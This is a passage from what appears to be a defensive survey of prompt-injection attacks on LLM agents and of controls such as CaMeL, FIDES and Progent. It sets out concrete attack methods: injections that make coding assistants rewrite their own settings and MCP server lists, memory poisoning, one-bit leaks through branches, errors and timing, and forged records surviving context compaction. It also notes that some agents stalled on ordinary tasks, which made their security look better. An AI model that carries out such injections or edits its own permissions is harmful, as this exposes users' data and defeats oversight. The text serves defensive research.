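**Tool descriptions and definitions** influence both the model and the policy. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), small edits to a tool's name or description can change which tool a model picks. An injected agent usually can't edit the definition of a tool someone else runs, but the tool's supplier can, and an injection can then exploit the change.

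*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. If a user's rule restricts only the command, it still allows the same command text after the update, but the agent can now choose a different shell, in which that text may do something else. The policy therefore allows more calls than before, although nobody has edited it.

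Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 servers and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept every old call valid. Software normally accepts such updates without asking for approval. Of these changes, 412 let the agent pass something it couldn't pass before. Most were probably harmless, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that determines something important, such as where data goes. The changes were concentrated in a few servers, so these figures don't give a rate for servers in general. The team also examined eight hosts and security scanners and found none that asks users to approve a tool again when its inputs widen, though it couldn't determine how two of them behave. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the official registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what a tool does.

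Tampering with **code and build files** can affect other systems. An agent may have no access to a company's publishing keys, but a build server that runs the agent's code might. If so, a hijacked agent that can edit the build instructions can use the keys through that server.

### When the agent can change its own permissions

An agent's settings are often stored in ordinary files that list the commands it may run without asking, the tools it should load and the folders it may open. If the agent can write to these files, an injection can make it edit them to expand its own permissions.

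The process can be written as an iteration. Let *R*₀ = *A*(*P*₀) be the calls within the agent's reach at the start. In each round, add every call allowed by any policy *P*′ that the agent could put into force using calls already within reach:

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ ⋃ *A*(*P*′)

The table follows an invented coding assistant through three rounds. It is an illustration, and no real product has exactly these weaknesses.

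| Round | New calls within reach | Permission-setting file it can now write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read web pages and edit files in one project | The project's settings, which list commands that need no approval |
| 1 | Run any command as the user, and so edit any of the user's files | The build server's instructions, stored in another project |
| 2 | Run commands on the build server with its cloud credentials | The cloud account's access rules |
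| 3 | Give any account in the company's cloud new permissions | None |

The assistant started with permission to edit files in one folder, which sounds modest, but that folder held the settings file that specified which commands needed approval. If the settings had been elsewhere, *R*₁ would have equalled *R*₀ and the process would have stopped at once. The number of writable files matters much less than whether any of them sets permissions.

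Here the set of reachable calls can only grow (*R*₀ ⊆ *R*₁ ⊆ *R*₂), whereas Progent guarantees that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. This guarantee holds only if the agent can't edit the policy directly, as a reference monitor requires.

Changes to settings also last. The forwarding rule in the Project X example is a small case of this. It changes the mail server's settings, and checks on the agent's later calls won't undo it.

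### Coding assistants that changed their own settings

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found this flaw in many coding assistants. They demonstrated it themselves and reported it to the developers.

In June 2025, the security blog Embrace The Red reported to Microsoft that GitHub Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot asked before running shell commands but could create and edit project files without asking, including one that could turn off every confirmation. An injection in a web page or source file could therefore let an attacker run commands on the developer's computer. At least one other researcher found the flaw independently, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

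According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), the code editor Cursor required its agent to get approval to edit a sensitive settings file, but not to create one. If a project had no file listing its MCP servers, a prompt injection could make the agent create one and run an attacker's code. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

Claude Code's sandbox later had a very similar gap. *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the sandbox failed to protect one settings file if the file didn't exist at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

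Injections have been able to change the controls on Kiro, AWS's coding assistant, more than once. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reported in 2025 that an injection could make Kiro approve its own commands and add malicious MCP servers. In February 2026, Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security reported that hidden text in a web page could make Kiro rewrite its list of MCP servers. Kiro then loaded the new list and ran the attacker's program with the user's permissions, though the user had approved only fetching the page. Fishbein's *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (2026) adds that Kiro sometimes asked about the changed list but loaded it whatever the user answered. AWS told the researchers in April that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. Amazon didn't give the flaw a catalogue number.

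AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a separate Kiro flaw that let the file-writing tool change files containing commands that run automatically when a developer opens a folder. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and credits the security company Cymulate.

The Hacker News (2025) lists Roo Code and Zed, along with Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, among products where an injection could run code by editing settings. In each of the detailed cases above, the developer had put some protection around dangerous actions but had treated writing a file as much less dangerous than running a command. That is true for most files, but not for the few that other software reads as instructions, which are often in the same folder as the code the agent is supposed to edit.

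### What narrow permissions leave exposed

Even if a company removes every excess permission, so that *A*(*P*) = *N*(*t*), the agent can still tamper with anything the task requires it to write, such as the Project X summary. A coding agent fixing a broken build may have to edit the build instructions, and a policy that lets it add the right line probably also lets it add a harmful one.

An assistant that remembers the user's preferences needs permission to write to memory, and it saves a false preference through the same call as a true one. Without that permission, it couldn't remember preferences at all.

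Narrow permissions also suit only one task. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token with read access to one repository is right for summarising its issues, but not for fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

### Protecting settings, tool definitions and memory

The most direct countermeasure is to keep every file that sets permissions where the agent can't write to it. The cases above suggest it is easy to overlook files that don't exist yet, so protecting a whole settings folder is safer than listing the files in it. The protection also has to cover other programs' settings, which are just as easy to overlook. Embrace The Red warns that many developers use several agents in the same project, and one agent could add permissions to another's settings.

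Protecting the settings makes an assistant somewhat less convenient. Developers often want it to set up a project, which includes writing build tasks and adding tools, and they must now do this themselves or approve each change. A change should also take effect only after the user has approved it, which would have made a difference in Kiro.

For tool definitions, a host can record the version that the user approved and ask again if it changes. Ameur and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when to ask, using 565 updates to the 39 servers:

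| Rule | Approvals requested | Asks when an update lets the agent pass something new? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about any change to a tool's inputs | 1,197 | Yes |
| Ask only if old calls would stop working | 617 | Not if old calls still work |
| Ask if the tool accepts something new, or if the software can't tell | 645 | Yes, apart from possible errors in the checker |

The third rule, the paper's own proposal, prompts the user only slightly more often than the second and covers the changes that matter for security. It produces a little over one request per update, plus approvals for newly added tools. Somebody with 20 servers would still get a lot of prompts, most of them for harmless changes. None of the rules detects a server that keeps the same inputs but starts doing something different with them.

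The software can store each memory with a permanent record of where it came from, which extends the labels of information-flow control across sessions. If an agent later tries to send data to an address it remembers from a stranger's email, the software refuses unless someone has since marked the address as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested such a design against four published attacks. None of 1,152 attempts succeeded, compared with 38.2% against an undefended agent, and each agent completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks. The protection also held when the attacker waited up to eight sessions. The design does need a way to promote untrusted memories, since the agent completed fewer tasks without one, but someone could promote a memory by mistake.

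### Starting with read-only access

A host can let an agent read freely but ask the user before the agent writes. Yao and colleagues estimated the effects of this change and two others by pairing the destructive tools in their sample with 25 applications and working out what would happen in each pairing. They did the same for tools that looked destructive but weren't, to see how often users would face a needless question.

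| Default behaviour | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

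Changing the hosts' default prevents most unapproved actions, while passing on servers' questions barely helps because few servers send any. However, changing the default would show users a prompt for 83% of the pairings with harmless tools, and people approve most of the prompts they see. The last option prevents every unapproved action, but mostly by making the tools unusable in today's applications.

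These percentages count each application equally, however many people use it. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers today's unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%. The third option also depends on servers labeling their tools accurately, and a malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only.

### Permissions that expire

Short-lived credentials remove the excess permissions that build up between tasks. Parkinson and colleagues propose going further by metering any extra permission the agent uses. The agent starts with a small baseline and can get more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each minute of extra permission draws on a budget that slowly refills. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access.

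The price rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If *φ* is the share of that combination that the session already has, the multiplier is

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

If the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, a session with one of them has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The software refuses any request that would complete the set. Giving up a permission doesn't reset the count, because whatever the agent read is still in its context. The planner can see each tool's weight, so it can choose a tool with a lower weight or return a permission early. A hijacked planner would ignore the weights, but separate software enforces the limits.

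This proposal has no test results, and someone has to choose all the weights and limits. Expiry also does little against a fast attack. An injected agent with write access can change a settings file in a single call, and the change remains after the permission expires. Parkinson and colleagues allow an organisation to forbid particular operations outright, and it would be sensible to forbid changes to the agent's own settings.

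### Logs and backups that the agent can't alter

Some tampering will succeed, so a company also needs a way to find and undo it. AWS and the SANS Institute recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, according to Help Net Security. They also recommend recording every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can edit. If the agent could write to these stores, an injection could delete the backups and the evidence of tampering.

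The log is a useful safeguard, but it also creates risks. It holds everything the agent has read, including private emails and any passwords in them, and the fact that nobody can edit it complicates customers' requests to have their data deleted. Investigators should be careful about using another agent to read the log, because it contains the original injection.

Backups can restore a deleted file or an altered record, but they can't retrieve a leaked document. They help only if somebody notices the damage. A deleted folder is obvious, but a budget changed from 40,000 to 400,000 may go unnoticed for months, and every backup made in that time will contain the wrong figure.

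## What still gets through after structural measures

Suppose a company has built its agent around a fixed program, labelled its data and put every settings file out of the agent's reach, and all of this works as designed. An attacker can still put text into the user's mailbox, and the agent still has to use that text. The harm that remains possible is the residual risk. An access policy can remove some of this risk and limit some more, but has no effect on the rest.

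### False values in a fixed plan

Even in a fixed program, untrusted data supplies some of the values later. In the Project X program, the quarantined model fills in two of them, the lead's address and the summary, so an attacker who hijacks that model controls both. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could simply instruct the model to write an empty summary, and the planner wouldn't detect this because it never processes the text.

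The two gaps are worse together. The quarantined model has all eleven messages in its prompt, so an injection could make it return their full text as the "summary" and give the attacker's address as the lead's address. A single planned email would then send the whole thread to the attacker.

How much a policy helps depends on how much someone knows in advance about the right value. If the user always pays rent to the same account, a rule that allows only that account removes the risk. If the user knows only that the rent is below £1,500, a rule can cap the loss from each payment. A policy does nothing for free text, because nobody can write a rule that describes the correct summary. Requiring every argument to come from trusted data would stop the empty summary, but it would also stop every other summary of a stranger's email.

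The same problem arises when the model's output could leak a secret. Dongol analyses a plan in which the quarantined model reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, then writes a reply that is sent to the attacker. An injection in the email can make the model quote the notes. Software that uses labels like CaMeL's can prevent this leak by blocking any reply derived from the notes, but this also blocks honest replies and makes the task impossible.

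### Tasks in which untrusted text must choose the action

A user may want the agent to read an email and, if the email contains a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. For this to work, the email has to influence what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for controls outside the model, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

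Costa et al. suggest having the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. This is a partial solution because an injection can still make the model choose the wrong action. A policy can limit the harm by restricting each action's arguments, for instance by allowing the agent to forward emails only to colleagues.

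Another defense is to ask the user for approval, but the software must tie that approval to the specific action the user approved. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the software treats this as permission for the next call to the sending tool. An injected call runs first, sends private data to the attacker and uses up the approval, so the software blocks Alice's reply. A limit on the number of calls can fail in the same way. If the agent may send one email per task, an injection can use that email to leak a secret before the planned reply goes out.

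The remedy is to have the user approve the exact call, including its text and recipient. Dongol proves that only approved messages can then be sent, whatever sending calls the injection specifies, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. However, the user still has to judge each message, and people approve most of what they see.

If the user has told the agent to do whatever an email says, no policy can distinguish an attack from a legitimate instruction. A standing list of forbidden actions can still limit the damage.

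### Misleading the user through text alone

An injection can make the agent tell its user that the project lead wants an invoice paid today, to a new account. If the user believes this and pays the invoice by hand, controls on the agent's tool calls can't stop the payment, because the agent doesn't make it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals. The FIDES policies don't cover it either.

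The software could check the answers too. Costa and colleagues note that their design allows this, but a rule that answers must derive from trusted data would prevent the agent from telling its user about any email from a stranger. A more practical option is to show which passages an answer relies on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this for an assistant that summarises product reviews. The user then has to check the passages, and people who can see which reviews the assistant cites can write new ones to exploit the pattern.

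An access policy does not prevent false statements in an answer. But by allowing images only from known sites, it can stop the answer from leaking private data through an image's web address.

### What counts as a leak

Many useful agents disclose private data on purpose, so a test for leaks has to distinguish intended disclosure from theft. The strictest classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would fail this standard.

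Dongol's standard, relative security, is more lenient. It requires that a successful injection never lets the attacker distinguish between two possible secrets that they couldn't have distinguished without it. The test works as follows:

1. Take two possible versions of the user's private data, such as two different reset codes.
2. Run the agent once with each version, using the same emails from the attacker both times.
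3. Compare what the attacker sees. If it differs, the agent has leaked something about which version is real.
4. Look for the same leak in a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same software checks but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The attacker may send the reference agent different emails.

The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can reproduce every leak.

For example, suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker's email instead tells the assistant to send the calendar, and it does. This doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with an ordinary meeting request. If an injection also makes the assistant include a password reset code, the assistant violates relative security, because no email could have made the reference agent reveal the code.

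Dongol applies the test to 25 small agents and checks the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The test covers only leaks, so an agent can still pass if an injection makes it delete a folder and the attacker learns nothing from the deletion.

### How a branch leaks a secret

One of the agents that fails has labels on all its data, and every call it makes complies with its policy. Its plan looks roughly like this (the question in the third line is only an illustration):

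```
notes  = read_private_notes()
email  = read_email()
answer = ask_quarantined("Is this a meeting request? 1 or 0", notes, email)
if answer == 1:  send(to=sender, body="1")
else:            send(to=sender, body="0")
```

The policy forbids sending private data to the sender, who is the attacker. The leak happens in five steps:

1. The software labels the notes private and the email public. The answer derives from both, so it is private too.
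2. The attacker's email tells the quarantined model to answer 1 if the notes mention a merger and 0 if they don't. The model obeys.
3. The program compares the answer with 1 and chooses a branch. This isn't a tool call, so the software has nothing to check.
4. The program sends "1" or "0". The planner wrote both of these constants before the agent read anything, so both are public and the policy allows the email.
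5. The attacker receives a "1" and learns that the notes mention a merger.

The software would have blocked the program from sending `answer` itself, but the program sent a constant, and the notes affected only which constant it sent. Labels that follow data from one value to another don't detect this, because no private value went into the email. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow.

The reference agent doesn't have this leak. Its quarantined model gives the honest answer, which depends only on the email. The agent therefore sends the same digit for a given email whatever the notes contain, so no email can make it reveal anything about them.

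Each branch leaks one bit, so a program that answered 20 of the attacker's emails this way could leak a short secret such as a six-digit code. Stealing documents by this method would be very slow.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly into an output but not implicit flows, where an attacker infers data from the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues consider a guarantee that also covers implicit flows too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may read private data. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that control them. In this mode, both constants in Dongol's example would become private, and the software should block both emails, including an honest answer. Dongol hasn't modelled this mode.

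A policy that checks each call separately can't remove the leak, because each call is acceptable by itself. It can stop the attacker from seeing the emails by allowing them only to trusted recipients, or limit the leak by capping the number of emails. The easiest fix is to change the plan so that the quarantined model never receives the notes. It doesn't need them to recognise a meeting request, and without them its answer can't depend on what they contain.

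### Errors, refusals and timing

An attacker can also learn something when a program stops. Suppose the agent extracts a date from an email and a confidential note, then sends the email's sender a receipt. An injection makes the quarantined model return an invalid date only if the note mentions a merger. The program then fails before sending the receipt, and the attacker can infer from the missing receipt that the note mentions a merger. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated a leak through errors in their own system and another through indirect dependencies.

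*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on preparing CaMeL for use in companies, recommends that functions return a record marked "ok" or "error" instead of stopping the program. The program can then follow the same path and send the receipt in both cases.

A policy can cause such a leak by refusing a call. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent may fetch only one web page, a newsletter, so an injection can't put a secret into a web address. But the injection can tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's page if it is 1. The policy allows the first request and blocks the second, so anyone who can see whether the request went out learns the bit, though each attempt leaks only one.

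Error messages can also reveal private information. Labels made Dongol's private-notes agent secure, but only if the attacker couldn't see the refused emails. An error message that displays the whole refused request can reveal the notes. Naming only the refused tool is harmless in that example, but in another example the tool's name alone revealed a private setting.

Requiring approval of each exact call still leaves a smaller leak through timing. Suppose Alice has just approved a reply, and an injected call tries to send a secret. The software blocks the call unless the secret is identical to the reply, in which case the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who can measure the timing learns whether the secret equals the reply, which is rarely useful.

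A timing attack can leak a secret by making a program wait for a number of seconds that depends on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes running tool calls in a fixed order on a fixed schedule, which would presumably make every run as slow as the slowest one. Language models' response times vary a lot, so an attacker would probably need many attempts to detect small differences. Access policies do little against these attacks beyond limiting how many calls the attacker can observe.

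### Wrong labels

Label-based controls depend on data being labeled correctly from the start. Software usually treats everything the user enters as trusted, for example, but a user may paste in text from a hostile web page. Narisetty and colleagues find that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to label data as it enters a real system, and they expect many deployments to fail at this step.

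The reader sets in FIDES can be wrong too, since people other than an email's sender and recipients may have seen it. Costa and colleagues also mention that a system might promote a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. If an attacker fooled the classifier, every later check would treat the document as trusted.

Stored memory can have the same problem. Dongol models a 2024 attack on ChatGPT in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages. In the model, each new session restores the agent's tools and then loads the memory as part of the trusted set-up. If the software treats the memory as untrusted, loading it removes the image tool and the attack fails.

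If data is mislabeled, a policy that relies on the label gives no protection against it. A blunt rule that ignores labels, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, still works and limits the damage. That is a good reason to keep some blunt rules even in a system with detailed labels.

### When an agent summarises its own history

Long sessions can produce label errors without any mistake by the user or developer. When a session approaches the limit of what the model can read, the software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message.

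When an agent's context is compacted, the summary mixes the user's requests with text from documents and possibly from attackers, and nothing reliably records who wrote which part. This matters for systems like Progent that draft a policy from the user's latest message. Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as the user's request and drafts a policy that allows a single payment to the attacker.

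Progent normally drafts one policy at the start of a session, so a later summary can't affect it. But when a session had two unrelated tasks, the agent completed the second in only 7 of 60 sessions with a single policy, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent drafted a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used per-request policies.

To isolate the cause, they varied what Progent received after compaction in AgentDojo's banking environment:

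| What Progent read as the user's message | Policy names the attacker's account | Policy allows the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue from where we left off" | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The follow-up, with the same summary placed in a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The same text was harmless as a tool result, so the danger came from its position. In a larger set of banking summaries that omitted the attacker's account number, 78 of 410 policies still allowed the attacker's payment, mostly because they didn't restrict the recipient.

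GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries behind the table, and newer models are better at recognising instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the injection in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. But they rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had written as ordinary data. In one test, the user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice and put a different account number in it. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies drafted from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when GPT-4o drafted them, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. No policy drafted from the user's own messages allowed that payment.

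Better summaries can't fully solve this, as Fei and colleagues prove. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy allows payment to an account in a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability for a record that the attacker forged. If the system sees only text, then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

where TV measures how well anyone could possibly tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With a TV of 0.05, a system that accepts 90% of legitimate accounts must accept at least 85% of forged ones. An injected instruction is easy to distinguish because ordinary records don't contain anything like it. A forged rent notice can look exactly like a real one.

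Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy drafter different inputs. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and preserves the message word for word through compaction. The agent reads the summary, while the policy drafter receives all the user's messages in order. If any message is missing, altered or out of place, the drafter receives nothing and the agent can't make any tool calls.

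In 40 sessions under attack, with the summary still in the user's position, this gate reduced completed attacks from 7 to 0 and raised completed user tasks from 9 to 13. With the summary moved to a tool result as well, the agent completed 19 tasks. Moving the summary without adding the gate also stopped these attacks, but in the rent test it left the policy without the landlord's account number, so the policy allowed payment to anyone.

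OpenAI changed Codex's automatic reviewer in October 2026 so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to say the user wanted to pay the attacker, the earlier reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments and the new reviewer approved none. CaMeL is less exposed because it attaches permissions to individual values instead of deriving them from the latest message. Attacks still succeeded after compaction in 3 of 36 cases.

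A policy drafted from the user's own messages removes the risk for any value the user has stated. It doesn't help with the Project X address, because the user left the agent to find it in the thread. For values the user hasn't stated, the software has to verify the document's source or ask the user.

### Steering a choice among permitted options

A booking assistant chooses a hotel using descriptions that the hotels write themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list several injections that a description could contain. One tells the assistant to add the user's personal data to the comments field, which a policy can prevent by requiring that field to be empty. Another tells it to book an expensive suite when the user wanted a simple room, and a price limit caps the cost. A third tells it to always book this hotel. If the hotel meets all the user's conditions, a policy won't block the booking,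 because the user might have wanted it.

The map-reduce pattern at least limits whom the attacker affects, since an injection can raise its own hotel's rating but can't lower a competitor's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that some of the remaining attacks are harmless because the attacker could have achieved the same result without an injection. A hostile product review can make the assistant tick every favourable category for that product, but an ordinary glowing review can do the same. Similarly, a hostile CV can raise its own score, as can a particularly good CV.

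This argument is convincing for the review, because a glowing review is no harder to write than one containing an injected instruction and has the same effect. It is weaker for the CV. A strong CV takes either years of work or a lie that the recruiter can read and check. An instruction in white text on a white background takes a minute to add, and a recruiter who looks only at the ranking won't see it. If the recruiter interviews the top ten, the hidden text may also deprive another applicant of an interview.

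Relative security relies on similar reasoning, and Dongol gives an example where it is clearly too lenient. An agent lets the attacker guess a secret once and replies whether the guess is right. An injection makes the agent send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets there is a guess that would have told them apart. But an attacker who could only guess might need a million attempts to find a six-digit code, whereas the injection reveals it in one. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the comparison can't use a different guess for each secret, and the agent does not meet it.

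The false budget figure can also do harm, because the summary omits its source and reaches the project lead in a message from somebody they trust. The attacker could have stated the figure openly in an email, but a colleague who read the thread would then have seen who wrote it.

### The four injections under four set-ups

The table compares the four injections into the Project X task under no control, structure only, policy only, and both. "Structure" means the four-line program with a privileged and a quarantined model, without labels. The broad policy lets the agent search the past week's mail and email anyone, but forbids mail rules. The narrow policy allows one search for "Project X" and one email to an address the user has confirmed. With policy only, the model still reads every email and chooses its own calls.

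| Injection | No control | Structure only | Broad policy only | Narrow policy only | Structure and narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox to an outsider | Succeeds | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Swap the recipient | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked if the user confirms the right address | Blocked if the user confirms the right address |
| Falsify the budget figure | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
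| Create a forwarding rule | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

An attack "succeeds" here if the controls allow it when the model follows the injection. With no controls, the agent has every tool the four attacks need, so they fail only if the model does not follow the injection.

**Forwarding the inbox** requires searching the whole mailbox and emailing the attacker, and the program contains neither step. It searches only for "Project X", but the attacker can still get the eleven messages it finds by changing the recipient. The broad policy permits both the search and the email, so it allows a week of other mail to reach the attacker. The narrow policy permits neither, so it blocks the attack with or without the program.

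**Swapping the recipient** works against the program because the quarantined model supplies the address, and against the broad policy because that policy accepts any address. The narrow policy accepts only the address the user confirmed, so the attack succeeds only if the user believes the attacker's claim about who leads the project. Adding the program to the narrow policy doesn't change this, since the program still takes the address from the thread and the policy still compares it with the confirmed one.

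**Creating a forwarding rule** fails against the program because none of its four lines creates a rule. The attack also fails when the model makes the call directly, because both policies forbid it. If the program and a policy were used together, the attack would have to get past each of them.

Adding the program to the narrow policy doesn't change the result for any of the four injections. The program is still useful, because the narrow policy depends on a correct draft and a user who confirms the address. If a company can manage only the broad policy, the program still prevents the agent from forwarding the inbox.

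**Falsifying the budget figure** succeeds in every column. Without any control, the model writes 400,000 instead of 40,000. In the program, the quarantined model writes the wrong figure and the controller passes it on unread. Both policies check which tool the agent uses, and the narrow one also checks who receives the email, but both are correct in this attack. Combining the controls doesn't help, because none of them has access to the real budget. The company could have the agent take the figure from its accounting system instead of the emails, if the attacker can't write to that system. Otherwise, somebody has to check the figure against a trusted source before the project lead acts on it.

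## What tests show about security and lost usefulness

The CaMeL, FIDES and Progent papers each test their own system on AgentDojo, whose tasks suit a control that fixes a plan or policy early. Other researchers have since tested some of these systems on harder tasks and against better attacks. None of these tests compares structural controls and access policies on equal terms, but together they show what each system loses and why.

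### Tasks that need a new plan halfway through

A typical AgentDojo task is to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`. The agent can plan both calls, one to read the file and one to send the money, before it opens anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that all but 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks can be planned this way, and that the benchmark's emails and files rarely contain instructions the agent should follow. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction in the material it reads.

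The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. In every task, the agent has to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may hold a payment of more than $500 until the agent enters a one-time password sent to the user's inbox. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average and the agent chooses from about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each user task is paired with 9 or 10 attacker goals, giving 560 attack cases.

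The table shows the results for an older and a newer model. Completion rates are for runs without an attack.

| Control | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 71.7% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 28.3% | 0.2% |

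CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Its program has no step for a password that the user's request didn't mention. A planner could add a branch for passwords, as the screen-operating version of CaMeL does for cookie banners, but it would need to include a branch for every such obstacle in advance.

Progent can revise its policy during a task, but the model that writes the policy struggled to assign the right permissions among so many tools. The mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. With GPT-4o, Progent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks.

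DRIFT also starts from a plan, but its validator can approve departures from it. With GPT-4o it kept more than half of the undefended agent's usefulness, but with GPT-5.1 it completed only one task, compared with 37 for the undefended agent. Hao Li led the work on both AgentDyn and DRIFT, so the benchmark is an independent test of CaMeL and Progent but not of DRIFT.

The low attack success rates are weak evidence of security. An agent that gets stuck before it reads an injection can't follow it, and AgentDyn's figures don't separate these cases from attacks that a control blocked. Attack success rates would be more informative if they covered only tasks that the protected agent can complete when not under attack.

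The benchmarks' designs also make the completion rates extreme. A fixed program was bound to do well on AgentDojo and badly on AgentDyn, where every task needs a new plan. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its developers' test, so an assistant whose work was split evenly between the two kinds of task might complete roughly 38%. AgentDojo is probably the better guide for an email assistant, whose steps rarely depend on what it reads, and AgentDyn for an agent that navigates unfamiliar websites.

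### Stock attacks and missing users

Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because the standard attack text was probably in the training data of newer ones. That text presents the attacker's instruction as an important message that the agent must deal with first. Without any control, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than 1% of the time. Progent therefore had very few successful attacks to prevent, but it still reduced the share of tasks completed by 55 percentage points.

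This would be a very bad trade-off if real attackers used only the standard text. Against Sonnet 4.5 without any control, the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0% when Li and colleagues wrote attacks tailored to their scenarios. They describe all their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models and intend AgentDyn mainly as a test of usefulness.

The agents also kept stopping to ask for confirmation, which lowered their scores because there was no user to answer. The team told them to finish every task without asking. This is a sensible way to test unattended agents, but CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT all refer some decisions to the user. Without a user, the test software has to either approve all these requests, which makes a control look less secure than it would be with a careful user, or refuse them all, which makes it look less useful.

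The rule for when an agent asks for approval can change the attack success rate even without a structural control. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo with the default system prompt. The researchers inspected the runs and found that this was partly because the agent often did nothing, putting off payments with missing details. They then told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification.

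AgentDojo has two further flaws that affect comparisons between defences. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that some injections overwrite text that the user's task needs. If an injection replaces the contents of the December bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attack, so the benchmark understates utility under attack. AgentDojo also places an injection in the main text of a personal website owned by Dora, a harmless character. A stranger couldn't normally write there, and a defence that judges text by its source can't tell Dora's words from the attacker's. AgentDyn puts its web injections in advertising banners instead.

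### Controls on shell commands

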